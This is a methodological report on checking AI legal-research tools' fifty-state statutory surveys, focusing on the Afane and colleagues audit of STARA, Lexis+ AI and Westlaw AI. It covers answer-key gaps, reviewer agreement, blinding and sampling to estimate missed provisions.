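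The Alaska example was typical. Westlaw AI gave 21 apparent false positives on this question, and only one was valid. Afane and colleagues found that the other 20 followed patterns much like those above, involving child support statutes, recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, and arrangements between states' unemployment systems. Once a team has written a rule for each pattern, its readers can handle new examples quickly and consistently.

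### West Virginia and Michigan: the same "yes", opposite verdicts

STARA, the Stanford research system, twice answered this question "yes" where the key had "no". One of those answers was for West Virginia and cited section 21A-6-17 of its code. A single sentence in the official text, West Virginia Legislature's *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits*, dated July 31, 2026, passes both tests. Under that sentence, the commissioner "shall deduct and withhold" overissuances from the unemployment compensation of a person who owes them.

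The section applies only if the Department of Human Services has arranged to reimburse the commissioner's administrative costs. The amount must also come from a written agreement between the person and the department, or from legal process such as a court order. The code doesn't show whether the reimbursement arrangement exists. This doesn't affect the verdict if the question is about legal authority, but it would if the question were about actual practice.

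The section also opens with a cross-reference, "Notwithstanding the provisions of section two, article ten". The cited provision, in the code published by the West Virginia Legislature, exempts benefits from debt collection, with exceptions for child support, federal tax levies and debts for necessaries but none for food stamps. A checker who read only this exemption would conclude that West Virginia forbids the deduction, but "notwithstanding" means that the other section overrides the exemption and allows the deduction.

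West Virginia covers child support in a separate section, *Child support intercept of unemployment benefits* (West Virginia Legislature). This is another reason not to treat a child support statute, like the one Westlaw AI cited for Alaska, as authority to collect food stamp debts.

Afane and colleagues classed West Virginia as a gap in the answer key. A recent change in the law doesn't explain the gap, because Justia's *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits* (2005) shows that the section was already in the 2005 code. The Labor Department's attorneys may have meant to list only states that actually make the deductions. This is a guess, but it shows why reviewers need to agree on what the question means before they blame the tool or the key.

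STARA's other "yes" was for Michigan and cited section 421.11. The section runs to six pages in the official text of July 2025 (Michigan Legislature, *Michigan Employment Security Act*, 1936). It requires the unemployment agency to give wage and benefit information to the US Department of Agriculture and to agencies that run the food stamp program. They may use it to determine who is eligible and for how much, or to investigate fraud. The section also permits using the information to collect child support, but not to collect food stamp debts.

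The section does allow Michigan's unemployment agency to collect benefits that a claimant owes to another state, if that state's agency requests it. Food stamps, unemployment benefits and debt collection therefore all appear in the same section, which may be why the system misread it. But no sentence connects them in the way the answer requires. The section also refers to a computer data-matching system, whose use a Michigan statute restricts to purposes such as verifying eligibility for aid. Afane and colleagues labeled the Michigan answer a reasoning error, and the text supports that label.

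### Writing the verdict down

A useful record lets somebody else reach the same verdict, or see exactly where they part ways with it. One for West Virginia might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does state law authorize deducting food stamp overissuances from unemployment benefits? |
| Tool's answer | Yes, citing W. Va. Code § 21A-6-17 |
| Text read | Official code, version of July 31, 2026 |
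| Decisive words | "shall deduct and withhold from any unemployment compensation" |
| Conditions | Written agreement or legal process; reimbursement of costs |
| Other provisions read | Article 10, section 2, which § 21A-6-17 overrides |
| Verdict | Citation supports the answer; gap in the answer key |
| Still open | Whether the reimbursement arrangement exists; any court decisions |

The "decisive words" field is the most important. Nobody could fill it in for Michigan, because section 421.11 has no words that authorize the deduction. A reader with only a general impression that the section "covers food stamps and unemployment" would discover this when trying to complete the record.

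Anderson and colleagues advise keeping the legal text, all citations, the coder's reasons and any doubts with each answer. They also recommend software that shows the text and the question together. Coders who move between a rulebook, a spreadsheet and a statute have many chances to enter the right answer in the wrong place.

For AI answers, the record should also include the tool's version, the date and the exact prompt. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to shorten the background they gave it, though they say the questions stayed the same. But where their appendix compares the prompts for a question about alcohol and drug rules, the Westlaw prompt is about whether the state looks beyond a worker's last employer when it disqualifies people for gross misconduct. Elsewhere in the appendix, a passage with a Colorado caption has different subsection numbers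 from the ones they discuss, and its history note looks like another state's. Both may be slips in preparing the appendix that had no effect on the results, and a published record for each item would let readers check.

### The second reader

At the start of Temple's projects, two researchers independently answer the same questions about every law, and a supervisor compares their answers. Once the researchers differ on fewer than 5% of answers, the supervisor reduces this double reading to 20% of the records. Near the end, someone new to the project (a "naïve coder") recodes 20% of all the records.

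The same 5% threshold applies to the earlier job of finding the relevant laws. In an example from the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Quality Control Research* (2022), two researchers find 100 laws between them in ten states. Both find 96 of the laws, and only one finds each of the other four, so the rate of divergence is 4 / 100, or 4%. (The module's written formula would give 96%, but the example shows that 4% is intended.) In a fifty-state project, two people would research each of the first ten states and, if they agreed well enough, 8 of the remaining 40. The other 32 states would have one researcher, plus the supervisor's review and spot checks.

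Double reading is good at catching slips. In the module's Alabama example, one researcher lists four sections on distracted driving and the other lists three, having missed a section about drivers under 18. Double reading is much worse at catching mistakes that both readers make. People who have worked together for months also develop shared, unwritten habits. The naïve coder, who lacks those habits, tests whether the written rules are enough to produce the same answers.

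A low divergence rate can also be misleading when most answers are easy. Suppose 48 of 50 states plainly have no provision on some question and the other two are hard. Two readers who disagree about both hard states have a divergence rate of 2 / 50, or 4%, and would pass Temple's threshold. Cohen's kappa partly corrects for such easy agreement. A team can also measure divergence for each question and keep double-reading the questions on which readers often disagree.

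Anderson and colleagues regard divergence above 1% or 2% as a cause for concern, which is stricter than the modules' 5%, although the same Temple center published their guide. The purposes differ somewhat, since the 5% threshold is for deciding when a team may cut back on double reading and the lower one is for judging the quality of the data. But a team that stopped revising its rules at 4% divergence would meet the modules' standard and fall short of Anderson and colleagues'.

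When readers disagree, Temple's supervisor meets with both of them to find the cause as well as the right answer, and each explains what they did. If one reader missed a subsection, the supervisor corrects the record, and retrains that reader if it keeps happening. If both read carefully but understood the question differently, the problem is in the rule. For example, two readers might disagree about West Virginia because one thinks that authority "exists" only once the reimbursement arrangement is in place. The team then needs a rule about unmet conditions, and has to reread every earlier record that the new rule could change. It should also keep both original verdicts so that it can calculate how often the readers disagreed.

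Anderson and colleagues describe a lighter version for teams that can't have two people read everything. A senior attorney recodes a random sample early in the project, and the team revises its instructions until the error rate is acceptably low. One person then codes the rest, and the team publishes the error rate with the data.

### What experts agreed on

In 2013 and 2014, the Temple program put proposed standards for this work to fifteen people with experience of fifty-state surveys, legal datasets or related work. It used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals separately, see the group's ratings and comments, and then rate the unsettled ones again. The scale ran from 1 to 5, and an average of 4 counted as consensus. Twenty-eight standards made it through, including three that fell just short of 4 but had support in the panel's comments or other answers. These are some of them:

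| Standard | Final average |
|---|---|
| A codebook and a research protocol accompany every dataset | 4.6 for each |
| The team keeps the legal text in an organized record | 4.5 |
| The team reviews the accuracy of coding continuously | 4.5 |
| The dataset records when each law took effect | 4.3 |
| Reliable coding requires a second coder | 4.3 |
| The team follows an explicit plan, such as double coding until 95% of answers match and 20% after that | 4.1 |

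The panel agreed less on details, such as how often to update a dataset. Some members worried about resources, because a second reader is normal in science but uncommon in legal research. Experienced people considered these practices sound, but their ratings don't measure how many errors each practice prevents, which would require an experiment. The panel was also thinking of people coding statutes rather than checking AI answers.

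### Starting from somebody else's answer

A proposed answer with a citation saves the reader a search, but it also suggests what to find. A reader who is told that Michigan's six-page section authorizes deductions before opening it will probably look for words that could mean that. They have less reason to do so if the section comes with a neutral question instead, such as "Which debts, if any, does this section let the agency deduct from benefits?"

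There is a good case for hiding the tool's conclusion until the reader has recorded a verdict on the cited text. The reader also doesn't need to know which tool produced the citation or what the answer key says. Hiding this information takes little work, since an assistant can prepare the list of questions and sections. The tool can still influence the reader, because its citation directs them to one part of the code. For a sample of questions, at least one reader should therefore start from the code's table of contents without seeing the citation. This also gives the team a chance of finding law that the answer left out.

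The choice of answers to read matters just as much. A reviewer with an answer key can save time by reading the law only where the tool and the key disagree. Afane and colleagues did this for STARA, and they acknowledge that they didn't systematically recheck provisions marked absent in both STARA's output and the key. This kind of check can raise the tool's score but not lower it, because each disagreement either stays an error or turns out to be a correct answer, and nobody looks at the cases where the tool and the key are both wrong.

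An invented example shows how much this could matter. A tool answers 1,000 questions and matches the key on 900. Readers examine the 100 mismatches and find that the tool was right in 60 of them, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. They then read a random 90 of the 900 matches and find 3 in which both the tool and the key were wrong. That suggests about 30 such cases in all:

- mismatches only: (900 + 60) / 1,000 = 96%
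- with the sample of matches: (900 − 30 + 60) / 1,000 = 93%

An answer can match the key and still cite law that doesn't support it. Afane and colleagues credit Lexis+ AI with three states on the food stamp question, all correct according to the key. The response they reproduce lists three states, including New Hampshire, for which it cites a provision on self-employment assistance and adds that the statute doesn't explicitly address food stamp overissuances. If New Hampshire is one of the three credited states, as it appears to be, Lexis+ AI got credit for a "yes" that its own citation doesn't support. The support check would have caught this, but only if someone had a reason to open a citation for an answer already marked correct.

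### What published AI audits report

Published audits differ in which of these safeguards they report. For example, Magesh and colleagues registered their questions in advance, and Vals AI used blind scoring by at least two people.

Afane and colleagues checked all of STARA's apparent false positives. They explain a number of verdicts in detail and quote the statutory text for some, so an outsider can check the verdicts for West Virginia and Michigan. In their sections on methods, results and limitations, they don't say how many people read each statute, whether anyone read it a second time, or how the team settled disagreements. They also don't mention blinding, an agreement rate or the date of the state codes they used. The team may have taken some of these precautions without describing them. Blinding would have been especially valuable because some of the researchers had helped to develop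 STARA and were deciding whether its apparent errors were real.

Studies in which people code the law without AI have similar omissions. Montanez's *Unified Search, Analysis, and Reporting Protocols in United States Policy Surveillance* reviews ten studies of state laws related to domestic violence. Eight used two or more coders, and six tested their coding on a sample first. Three didn't report how they resolved disagreements.

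## What did reading the state codes reveal about an AI fifty-state survey?

In March 2026, Afane and colleagues presented an audit of three AI tools that survey the law of all fifty states. They scored the tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, using a US Department of Labor publication as the answer key. According to the key, one of the tools, STARA, gave 181 false "yes" answers. The four researchers then read the statute behind each one and concluded that STARA was right in 135 cases, because the law contained a provision that the key omitted.

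The general finding that the key has many gaps is well supported. The exact scores are less certain. The comparison with the two commercial tools is even less certain, because nobody read the law behind most of their answers.

### How a government publication became an answer key

Hariri and Ho built LaborBench from the 2023 edition of the department's annual comparison of state laws, which has 86 tables in eight chapters. In most tables, each row is a state or territory and each column is a feature of its law. Hariri and Ho turned the column headings into questions and repeated each question for every row. For example, a column on state taxes became a question about whether people in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

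Hariri and Ho wrote another 1,272 yes-or-no questions from 20 of the tables. Some of these tables list only the states that have a provision, so a "no" in LaborBench may mean only that the state wasn't on the list.

In the preface to an earlier edition (2021) of its *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*, the U.S. Department of Labor warns that the publication is not an official interpretation of state law. The department refers readers to the statutes and regulations for the full text and asks states to report errors.

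The audit used 40 kinds of question, but some don't cover every state. Michigan, for instance, has 31.

### How the three tools ran

Surani and colleagues designed STARA to go through a whole code, whereas most retrieval systems fetch only the few passages that best match a question. Software splits the code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words. It attaches to each passage the headings above it, the definitions that apply to it, and any opening or closing words that complete its sentences. A keyword filter then discards passages that are clearly off topic. A language model checks every remaining passage against the researcher's criteria and generates a written explanation of the result.

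The attached context greatly improved precision. When Surani and colleagues tested versions of the system on federal crimes, precision was 0.58 with the bare text and basic instructions, 0.76 with better instructions and examples, and 0.96 once the software also supplied the opening and closing words. The full design reached 0.98.

For the audit, Afane and colleagues ran STARA on the states' unemployment insurance laws, with the questions in eight batches of five. Each batch had one keyword filter, which passed only text containing both a general term, such as "unemployment" or "benefit", and a term tied to the batch, such as "voluntary contribution". Provisions that used different words never reached the language model.

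Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, enough for the same background and question that STARA received. The researchers used its "full survey" mode, which covers all states at once and lists those that have the provision. They scored any state missing from the list as a "no". Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. They don't give the date of any of these runs.

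### The scores before anyone read the statutes

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Apparent false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 181 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 596 |
| Ordinary RAG (Hariri and Ho) | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | Not given |

Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI answered "yes" far too seldom. The STARA row can be used to estimate the share of "yes" answers in the key. STARA had 181 false positives and a precision of 0.76, which implies about 573 correct "yes" answers. Its recall of 0.87 implies that it missed about 86 others. The key therefore contains roughly 660 "yes" answers, or 40% of the questions. A tool that answered "no" to every question would be about 60% accurate, which is better than Westlaw AI and only slightly worse than Lexis+ AI.

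This estimate conflicts with the baseline that Afane and colleagues report for a tool that always answers "yes". They give it a precision of 0.50, which would require half the entries to be "yes". The conflict matters because they conclude that both commercial tools fall below the baseline on F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
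- always "yes", with 50% "yes" entries: 2 × 0.50 × 1 / 1.50 = 0.67
- always "yes", with 40% "yes" entries: 2 × 0.40 × 1 / 1.40 = 0.57

Westlaw AI's F1 is 0.64, below the published baseline but above the one that the other rows imply. The paper's introduction gives a third baseline figure, 73%. The researchers may have computed the published baseline from the corrected key, since adding 135 "yes" entries brings the share of "yes" entries to about 48%, but this is a guess. If so, the table compares a baseline computed on one key with commercial tools scored on another.

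Afane and colleagues also say the row for ordinary RAG shows the best system that Hariri and Ho tested, but its figures match the average of all the retrieval systems in that test. The most accurate one, which used Google's Gemini models both to search and to answer, scored 72%, so STARA leads it by 11 points, not 17. The models in that earlier test, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are also long out of date.

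Lexis+ AI's score depended on how many states each query covered. The researchers repeated 24 questions about excluded workers, such as elected officials and members of the National Guard, with only three states in each query. Half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. So the 64% in the table applies to the full-survey mode, and the product might have done much better if asked about a few states at a time. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions in both modes and was wrong on seven.

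### The question that exposed the gaps

Self-employment assistance lets unemployed people keep receiving benefits while they start a business. The key listed ten states with such a program or a law authorizing one. STARA found nine of the ten and named five others, which at first counted as errors.

Afane and colleagues looked up the five and accepted all of them. They found active programs in Maryland and Vermont, and authorizing laws without active programs in California and Washington. Minnesota has a program under another name, CLIMB, that pays benefits during training for entrepreneurs, and they judged it equivalent. Since all of STARA's supposed errors on this question had turned out to be correct answers, they then checked the rest.

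An older list complicates the Maryland verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program* (2014) reproduces the list from the department's 2013 edition, which includes Maryland as a state with a law but no active program. So the department's lawyers knew about Maryland's law ten years before the edition that left it out. They may have dropped it by accident or for a reason the audit doesn't discuss.

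The 2013 list also conflicts with the audit's description of Maryland's program as active, though the state may have started one since. The "yes" verdict stands either way, because an authorizing law is enough. But a statute can't show whether anyone runs the program it authorizes, and the compilers of a table headed "States with SEA Programs" have reason to care whether someone does.

### What the 181 readings found

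The full review sorted STARA's apparent false positives into 135 gaps in the answer key, 44 reasoning errors and two citations to the wrong state. About 75% of the apparent errors were therefore correct answers. The effect on the scores follows from the estimate of 573 correct "yes" answers:

- precision before: 573 / (573 + 181) = 0.76
- precision after: (573 + 135) / (573 + 181) = 0.94
- gain in accuracy: 135 / 1,647 = 8.2 percentage points

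Allowing for rounding, the gain raises accuracy from 83% to the 92% that Afane and colleagues report. Recall rises only from 0.87 to 0.89, because the review of false positives did not address the provisions that STARA had missed.

The number of those misses is unclear. The paper's text gives 69, but the published precision and recall imply between 80 and 92, even allowing for rounding, and the 83% accuracy figure points to the top of that range. The researchers may have excluded some misses after looking at them, for example where the rule is in a regulation that STARA didn't search, but they don't explain the difference. It has little effect on the result, since the corrected accuracy would be 93% with 69 misses.

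The gaps cluster in a few kinds of question. The largest group concerns waivers, the rules on when a state forgives a person who received too much in benefits. Afane and colleagues don't give a total for waivers, but they name the states for six other groups:

| Provision | States added to the key |
|---|---|
| Retirement payments unrelated to recent work don't count against a claimant | 16 |
| Special rules for dismissals over alcohol or drugs | 12 |
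| Special taxes on employers to repay loans or interest | 10 |
| A longer look-back period for past earnings | 6 |
| Self-employment assistance | 5 |
| Search for part-time work is acceptable | 3 |

In one of the clearest cases, the department's table listed financial hardship as California's only ground for a waiver. Section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also frees people from repayment if they were not at fault and recovery "would be against equity and good conscience". Another paragraph allows a waiver if the employer induced or coerced the person into the situation that caused the overpayment. Someone who relied on the table could wrongly tell a Californian that only hardship qualifies for a waiver.

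Afane and colleagues attribute the gaps to the difficulty of the work. States use different terms for the same idea, relevant language may be in a definition or cross-reference, and a keyword search fails when the phrasing is unusual. The gaps are also uneven across states, with nine in Michigan's 31 questions and none in Arizona or Kentucky.

The clustering may also arise because the department's lawyers read a column more narrowly than the LaborBench question is worded. Every state that fits only the wider reading would then look like an omission. For example, a column on loan repayment taxes might list only states that currently charge one. The 16 states in the first row of the table may therefore depend on one reading of the question, and a different reading could remove many of them at once.

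### How secure is the 92%?

A fair amount of disagreement about individual verdicts would lower the corrected score only modestly. If a second reader rejected 45 of the 135 gaps, STARA's precision would fall from 0.94 to 0.88 and its accuracy from 92% to about 89%. Half of its apparent false positives would still be correct answers. The claim that the key has many gaps is therefore much more certain than the 92% figure.

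Some of the remaining errors might deserve to count in STARA's favor. Afane and colleagues trace many of the 44 reasoning errors to expired rules, such as Michigan's old benefit formula, and the questions didn't clearly exclude expired rules.

Dates could push the score in the other direction. The department's 2021 edition covers the law as of January 1 of that year. If the 2023 edition did the same, a provision that a legislature passed in March 2023 would be missing from the key without anyone having overlooked it. The audit includes some later texts. The researchers reproduce a Utah section with amendments from the 2023 legislative session, and they cite the 2024 edition of Minnesota's statutes. Neither example shows that a particular gap is a new law. To rule out new laws as an explanation, someone would have to look up when each of the 135 provisions took effect, because the paper doesn't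 report those dates.

The people who made these judgments also had ties to the tool and the test. Daniel Ho, one of the four, helped develop both STARA and LaborBench. Emaan Hariri built LaborBench with him, and Derek Ouyang co-wrote Surani and colleagues' policy brief presenting STARA. Their knowledge of the tool and the answer key probably made the review better informed, but their ties also gave them a reason to hope that the tool was right.

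Appendices F and G of the audit, which explain further verdicts on two questions, describe the checking as comprehensive. Like the main text, they don't give the number of reviewers or any measure of agreement between them.

### The answers that nobody read

Afane and colleagues checked the commercial tools' apparent false positives on three questions in the main text, and on two more in the appendices. This table shows how many were valid:

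| Question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment assistance | 2 of 4 | 3 of 14 |
| Deducting food stamp debts | None to check | 1 of 21 |
| Alternative base period | 1 of 4 | 1 of 12 |
| *Total in the main text* | *3 of 8* | *5 of 47* |
| Benefit formula using several quarters' wages | 2 of 5 | 6 of 21 |
| Voluntary payments that lower an employer's tax | None to check | 0 of 16 |

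(For the alternative base period, the main text counts one valid Westlaw AI answer, while Appendix E calls all 12 errors.)

It is tempting to apply the main-text shares to all the unread answers:

- Lexis+ AI: 3/8 × 97 ≈ 36 valid
- Westlaw AI: 5/47 × 596 ≈ 63 valid

Adding these to the correct answers, as the researchers did for STARA, would raise Lexis+ AI from 64% to about 66% and Westlaw AI from 58% to about 62%, but the samples are too small to make these estimates reliable. If the samples were random, the true share of valid answers could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76% for Lexis+ AI (8 to 73 answers) and from 4% to 23% for Westlaw AI (about 20 to 140 answers).

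The samples weren't random either. Afane and colleagues call the three questions representative but don't report choosing them at random, and one is the self-employment question where they first noticed the gaps. Answers to the same question also tend to be right or wrong together. Westlaw AI's valid share, for example, was 29% on the benefit formula and zero on voluntary payments. The 47 answers are therefore closer to three independent observations than to 47, and different questions could have produced a very different estimate.

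The researchers give three reasons for reviewing only STARA's answers in full. Reading 596 statutes for Westlaw AI would have taken too long. Few of the statutes in Westlaw AI's sample were valid, which suggested that most of the rest were real errors. Lexis+ AI had the fewest false positives, and many of them overlapped with STARA's.

The first reason is a good one for Westlaw AI, whose long answers often cite several provisions, but it doesn't apply to Lexis+ AI, which had about half as many apparent false positives as STARA. If anything, the overlap is a reason to finish the review, because the team had already read the law for the answers the two tools shared. For Westlaw AI, a random sample of 100 from the 596 would have given a usable estimate with much less work than a full review.

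The researchers could have made a fairer comparison without any more reading. They had corrected 135 entries in the key and could have scored all three tools against the new version, but they don't report doing so. A commercial tool would gain a point for each of the 135 entries it had answered "yes" and lose a point for each it had answered "no". On self-employment assistance, the five corrections give STARA five more correct answers. Westlaw AI gains three and loses two. Lexis+ AI gains two and loses three, so the corrected key lowers its score even though it had found two provisions that the department missed.

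By the same reasoning, the commercial tools' scores on all the questions could rise only by a limited amount. If Westlaw AI had answered "yes" to all 135, its accuracy would rise by eight points, to about 66%. Lexis+ AI could gain at most four points, because it had only 97 apparent false positives. STARA would stay well ahead of both, but comparing its corrected 92% with the uncorrected 58% for Westlaw AI and 64% for Lexis+ AI overstates its lead. The like-for-like figure for STARA is its uncorrected 83%.

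### How much did the 300-character limit matter?

Westlaw AI may have done poorly partly because its query box limited how much the researchers could write. One question was whether a state's rules for farm labor differ from the federal ones. STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters of background on what counts as a farm, which activities are excluded and what counts as a difference. Westlaw AI received only the federal thresholds and an instruction to answer "true" only if the state's thresholds or weeks differed. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter prompt put Westlaw AI at a fundamental disadvantage on complex questions.

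They could have measured the effect by giving STARA or Lexis+ AI the same short prompts, but they don't report such a test. The limit also kept them from testing some complex questions on Westlaw AI, and they don't say how many. Westlaw AI's published rates and error count fit a total of roughly 1,530 to 1,590 questions better than 1,647, so perhaps 60 to 120 are missing.

The limit is a poor explanation for other errors. Whether a state lets employers make voluntary payments to lower their tax rate is a short question, and all 16 of Westlaw AI's extra "yes" answers to it were wrong. For Utah, it cited a rule on how to set the tax rate when one business buys another, and inferred that voluntary payments could affect the rate. For Tennessee, it described a 120-day deadline for voluntary payments and cited a section that doesn't mention either the deadline or the payments. (Its Virginia answer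 refers to "this 120-day deadline" while admitting that the statutes don't contain it. The number may have come from the background in the prompt.)

The low score is relevant to a lawyer choosing a product whatever its cause, because the limit comes with the product. But the audit can't show how well the underlying system reads statutes, because the short prompt may have contributed to the low score.

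### Earlier finds by the same system

STARA had already found gaps in human-compiled lists before the unemployment insurance audit. In 2025, Surani and colleagues tested it against the best available lists of federal crimes, of reports that federal agencies must send to Congress, and of San Francisco's city commissions:

| List | Already known | New finds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
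| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Reports to Congress (code sections) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The list of crimes came from a 2019 project by the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, which searched the United States Code for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". That search would miss a statute that creates a crime without using such a phrase. The list of reports came from the Clerk of the House of Representatives.

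Surani and colleagues didn't read all of the new finds. For each list, they took a random 50 of everything STARA had marked as relevant, known or new, and checked those by hand. The precision figures correspond to one, two and three errors in 50. Since the known entries had already passed through human hands, most of the errors are probably among the new ones. If all of them are, the sample rates imply these numbers of valid new finds:

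- crimes: 514 − (2% of 1,983) ≈ 474
- reports: 5,365 − (4% of 6,814) ≈ 5,092
- commissions: 33 − (6% of 144) ≈ 24

These numbers are rough because they rest on only 50 readings per list, but most of the new finds would still hold up. An earlier version of the paper also reported 2,305 crimes instead of 1,983 because it included duplicates.

Because there were fewer than 150 apparent misses, Surani and colleagues read them all and removed from the benchmark any entry that was irrelevant or no longer in force. The very high recall figures therefore measure recall against the cleaned list. They also rest on the assumption that STARA and the human compilers don't tend to miss the same provisions. The researchers concede that the two might, since both use keyword searches.

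Westlaw's survey tool was also tested on the crimes task. In the best of three runs it found about 7% of the known crimes, with a precision of at most 0.42, and it cited 121 provisions of the United States Code that don't exist. The task differed from the later audit because the tool had to find every matching provision in one enormous code instead of answering yes or no for each state.

All of these tests come from the same Stanford group, but the evidence that human lists have gaps doesn't depend on STARA. In 1982 the Justice Department set out to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were about 3,000. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service wrote that it knew of no search method that could produce an exact count of the reports Congress requires.

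## How can a check find what the answer left out?

Afane and colleagues could open the citations for STARA's extra "yes" answers, but had none to open for the provisions it missed. Williams (2026) makes the same distinction in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work. A reader can compare an error of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted statute, with the source. An error of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool never found, leaves nothing in the text to compare. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

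### How much can a careful reader notice?

Some missing law is close to the cited provision, so that conclusion is slightly too strong. In the invented Arden code, a reader who always checks a chapter's definitions will find § 301. But nothing in the code will lead that reader to a labor department regulation or a court decision, so Williams is right about law of that kind.

New York's model court rule, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A lawyer could verify every citation in a brief and still leave out the controlling decision. According to Williams, one New York judge considers such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, which may omit binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

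Omissions are also hard to catch in medicine. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) points out that links to a patient's records help a doctor catch a fact the AI invented, but that no equivalent safeguard exists for a fact it left out.

Incomplete answers are common in recent tests of legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate Vals AI test, tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions. The models could search the web and case law. An answer passed only if its citations were valid and it met every requirement on a list that practicing attorneys had written for the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 85% of the available marks, but it passed on only 43% of the questions.

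On average across the thirteen models, about 73% of answers failed. Only 4.3% of all answers met every requirement but failed because of a bad citation. Another 29.5% missed at least one of the most important requirements. An answer can miss a requirement by getting the point wrong or leaving it out, so these figures don't measure how often answers left something out. But they show that a check for bad citations alone would leave most of the failures unexplained.

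### How litigators measure what they missed

Lawyers already measure omissions in document review, where each side in a lawsuit searches its files for documents the other side has requested. Software often does much of the sorting. Because the collection is finite, a reviewer can check for omissions by drawing a random sample from all of it, including the documents the software rejected.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyze a case study of 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and judged 73 to be relevant. A generative AI tool had selected 64 of those 73:

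- estimated recall = 64 / 73 ≈ 88%
- 95% confidence interval: 78% to 94%

The expert read about 2% of the collection and got a usable estimate of how much the tool had missed. The estimate has a wide interval because it is based on only 73 documents. It also depends on what the expert considered relevant, and junior lawyers who reviewed the same collection rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted.

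A reviewer can also sample only the rejected documents, which lawyers call the null set. Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set.

Williams says measurement works in document review because the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that AI-generated legal writing has none of these advantages because each document is unique, checking one can take as much work as writing it, and an invented case in a filed brief is unacceptable even if the average error rate is low.

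### Is a state code more like a document collection?

The fifty state codes and a list of yes-or-no questions about them are both finite, so an auditor can estimate how often a tool misses a provision. The auditor can draw a random sample of LaborBench's 1,647 questions and research each one from scratch. In this respect, a statutory survey is much closer to document review than to the drafting that Williams has in mind.

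Finding what an answer left out is harder than document review. A reviewer can usually judge an email by reading it, but to confirm that a state has no provision on a subject, the reviewer has to search the state's law, including its regulations.

Sampling the sections that an AI tool left out does little to help a lawyer check an answer for a single case. Suppose the tool left out 2,000 sections of a code, and one of them contains the exception that decides the case. If she reads 100 at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 1,900.

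Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this result. To rule out *m* or more missed items in a rejected pool of *N* items, a checker must read a number of them proportional to *N/m*. They also prove that reading only the items a search returned, however many there are, can't put a useful limit on what it missed. An auditor who can tolerate a few dozen misses can therefore rely on a sample of the rejected pool, but a lawyer who can't tolerate even one needs a second, well-targeted search.

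### What STARA missed

Afane and colleagues report 69 false negatives for STARA, though their published recall implies somewhat more. Two of the 40 kinds of question accounted for 24 of the 69. One was whether a state accepts a search for part-time work. The other was whether it covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. Federal law requires coverage only of nonprofits with at least four workers over twenty weeks, and states that go further use widely varying language.

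The researchers take this clustering as a sign that the search failed rather than the reasoning, and they partly blame the keyword filters. To pass the filter for the nonprofit question, a text needed a specific term such as "nonprofit", "charitable", "church" or "four or more". A hypothetical statute that makes "any benevolent corporation liable for contributions on all wages it pays" contains no such term, so the language model would never see it unless the surrounding text happened to contain one.

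Afane and colleagues don't report how many of the 69 provisions the filters removed. Rerunning the two worst questions without a filter would have helped to answer this.

Other rules weren't in the statutes at all. Utah, Oregon and Nevada have their rules on part-time work in regulations or policy documents, which the Labor Department's tables include but STARA didn't search. Afane and colleagues argue that such misses reflect the choice of materials rather than bad legal reasoning. That is a fair point about the software, but a claimant in Utah who gets the answer "no" is still misinformed. A tool that searches only statutes should display a notice of that limit next to every negative answer.

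### When the tool and the key both say "no"

These misses came to light only because the department's lawyers had listed the provisions. Nobody systematically rechecked the answers where STARA and the key both had "no". The number of such answers follows roughly from the published scores:

- 1,647 questions − 660 "yes" entries in the key − 181 apparent false positives ≈ 806

If several searches all exclude a source, their agreement is some evidence that they were right, but it doesn't confirm it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives an example from a survey of published research. Four screening procedures all rejected the same 209 of 1,131 records, so the researchers never retrieved the full texts. A later run with a different AI setup kept 13 of the 209. The researchers reread those 13 titles and abstracts and found that 11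 were clearly irrelevant but two had deserved a full reading.

A checker could estimate how much this matters for STARA by researching a random sample of the 806 answers. If they researched 57 and every "no" was right, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 40 of the 806 were wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than eight were wrong, they would need to research about 250 and find no errors. The checker has to choose the whole sample before seeing any results, so that they aren't tempted to replace an awkward case or stop early.

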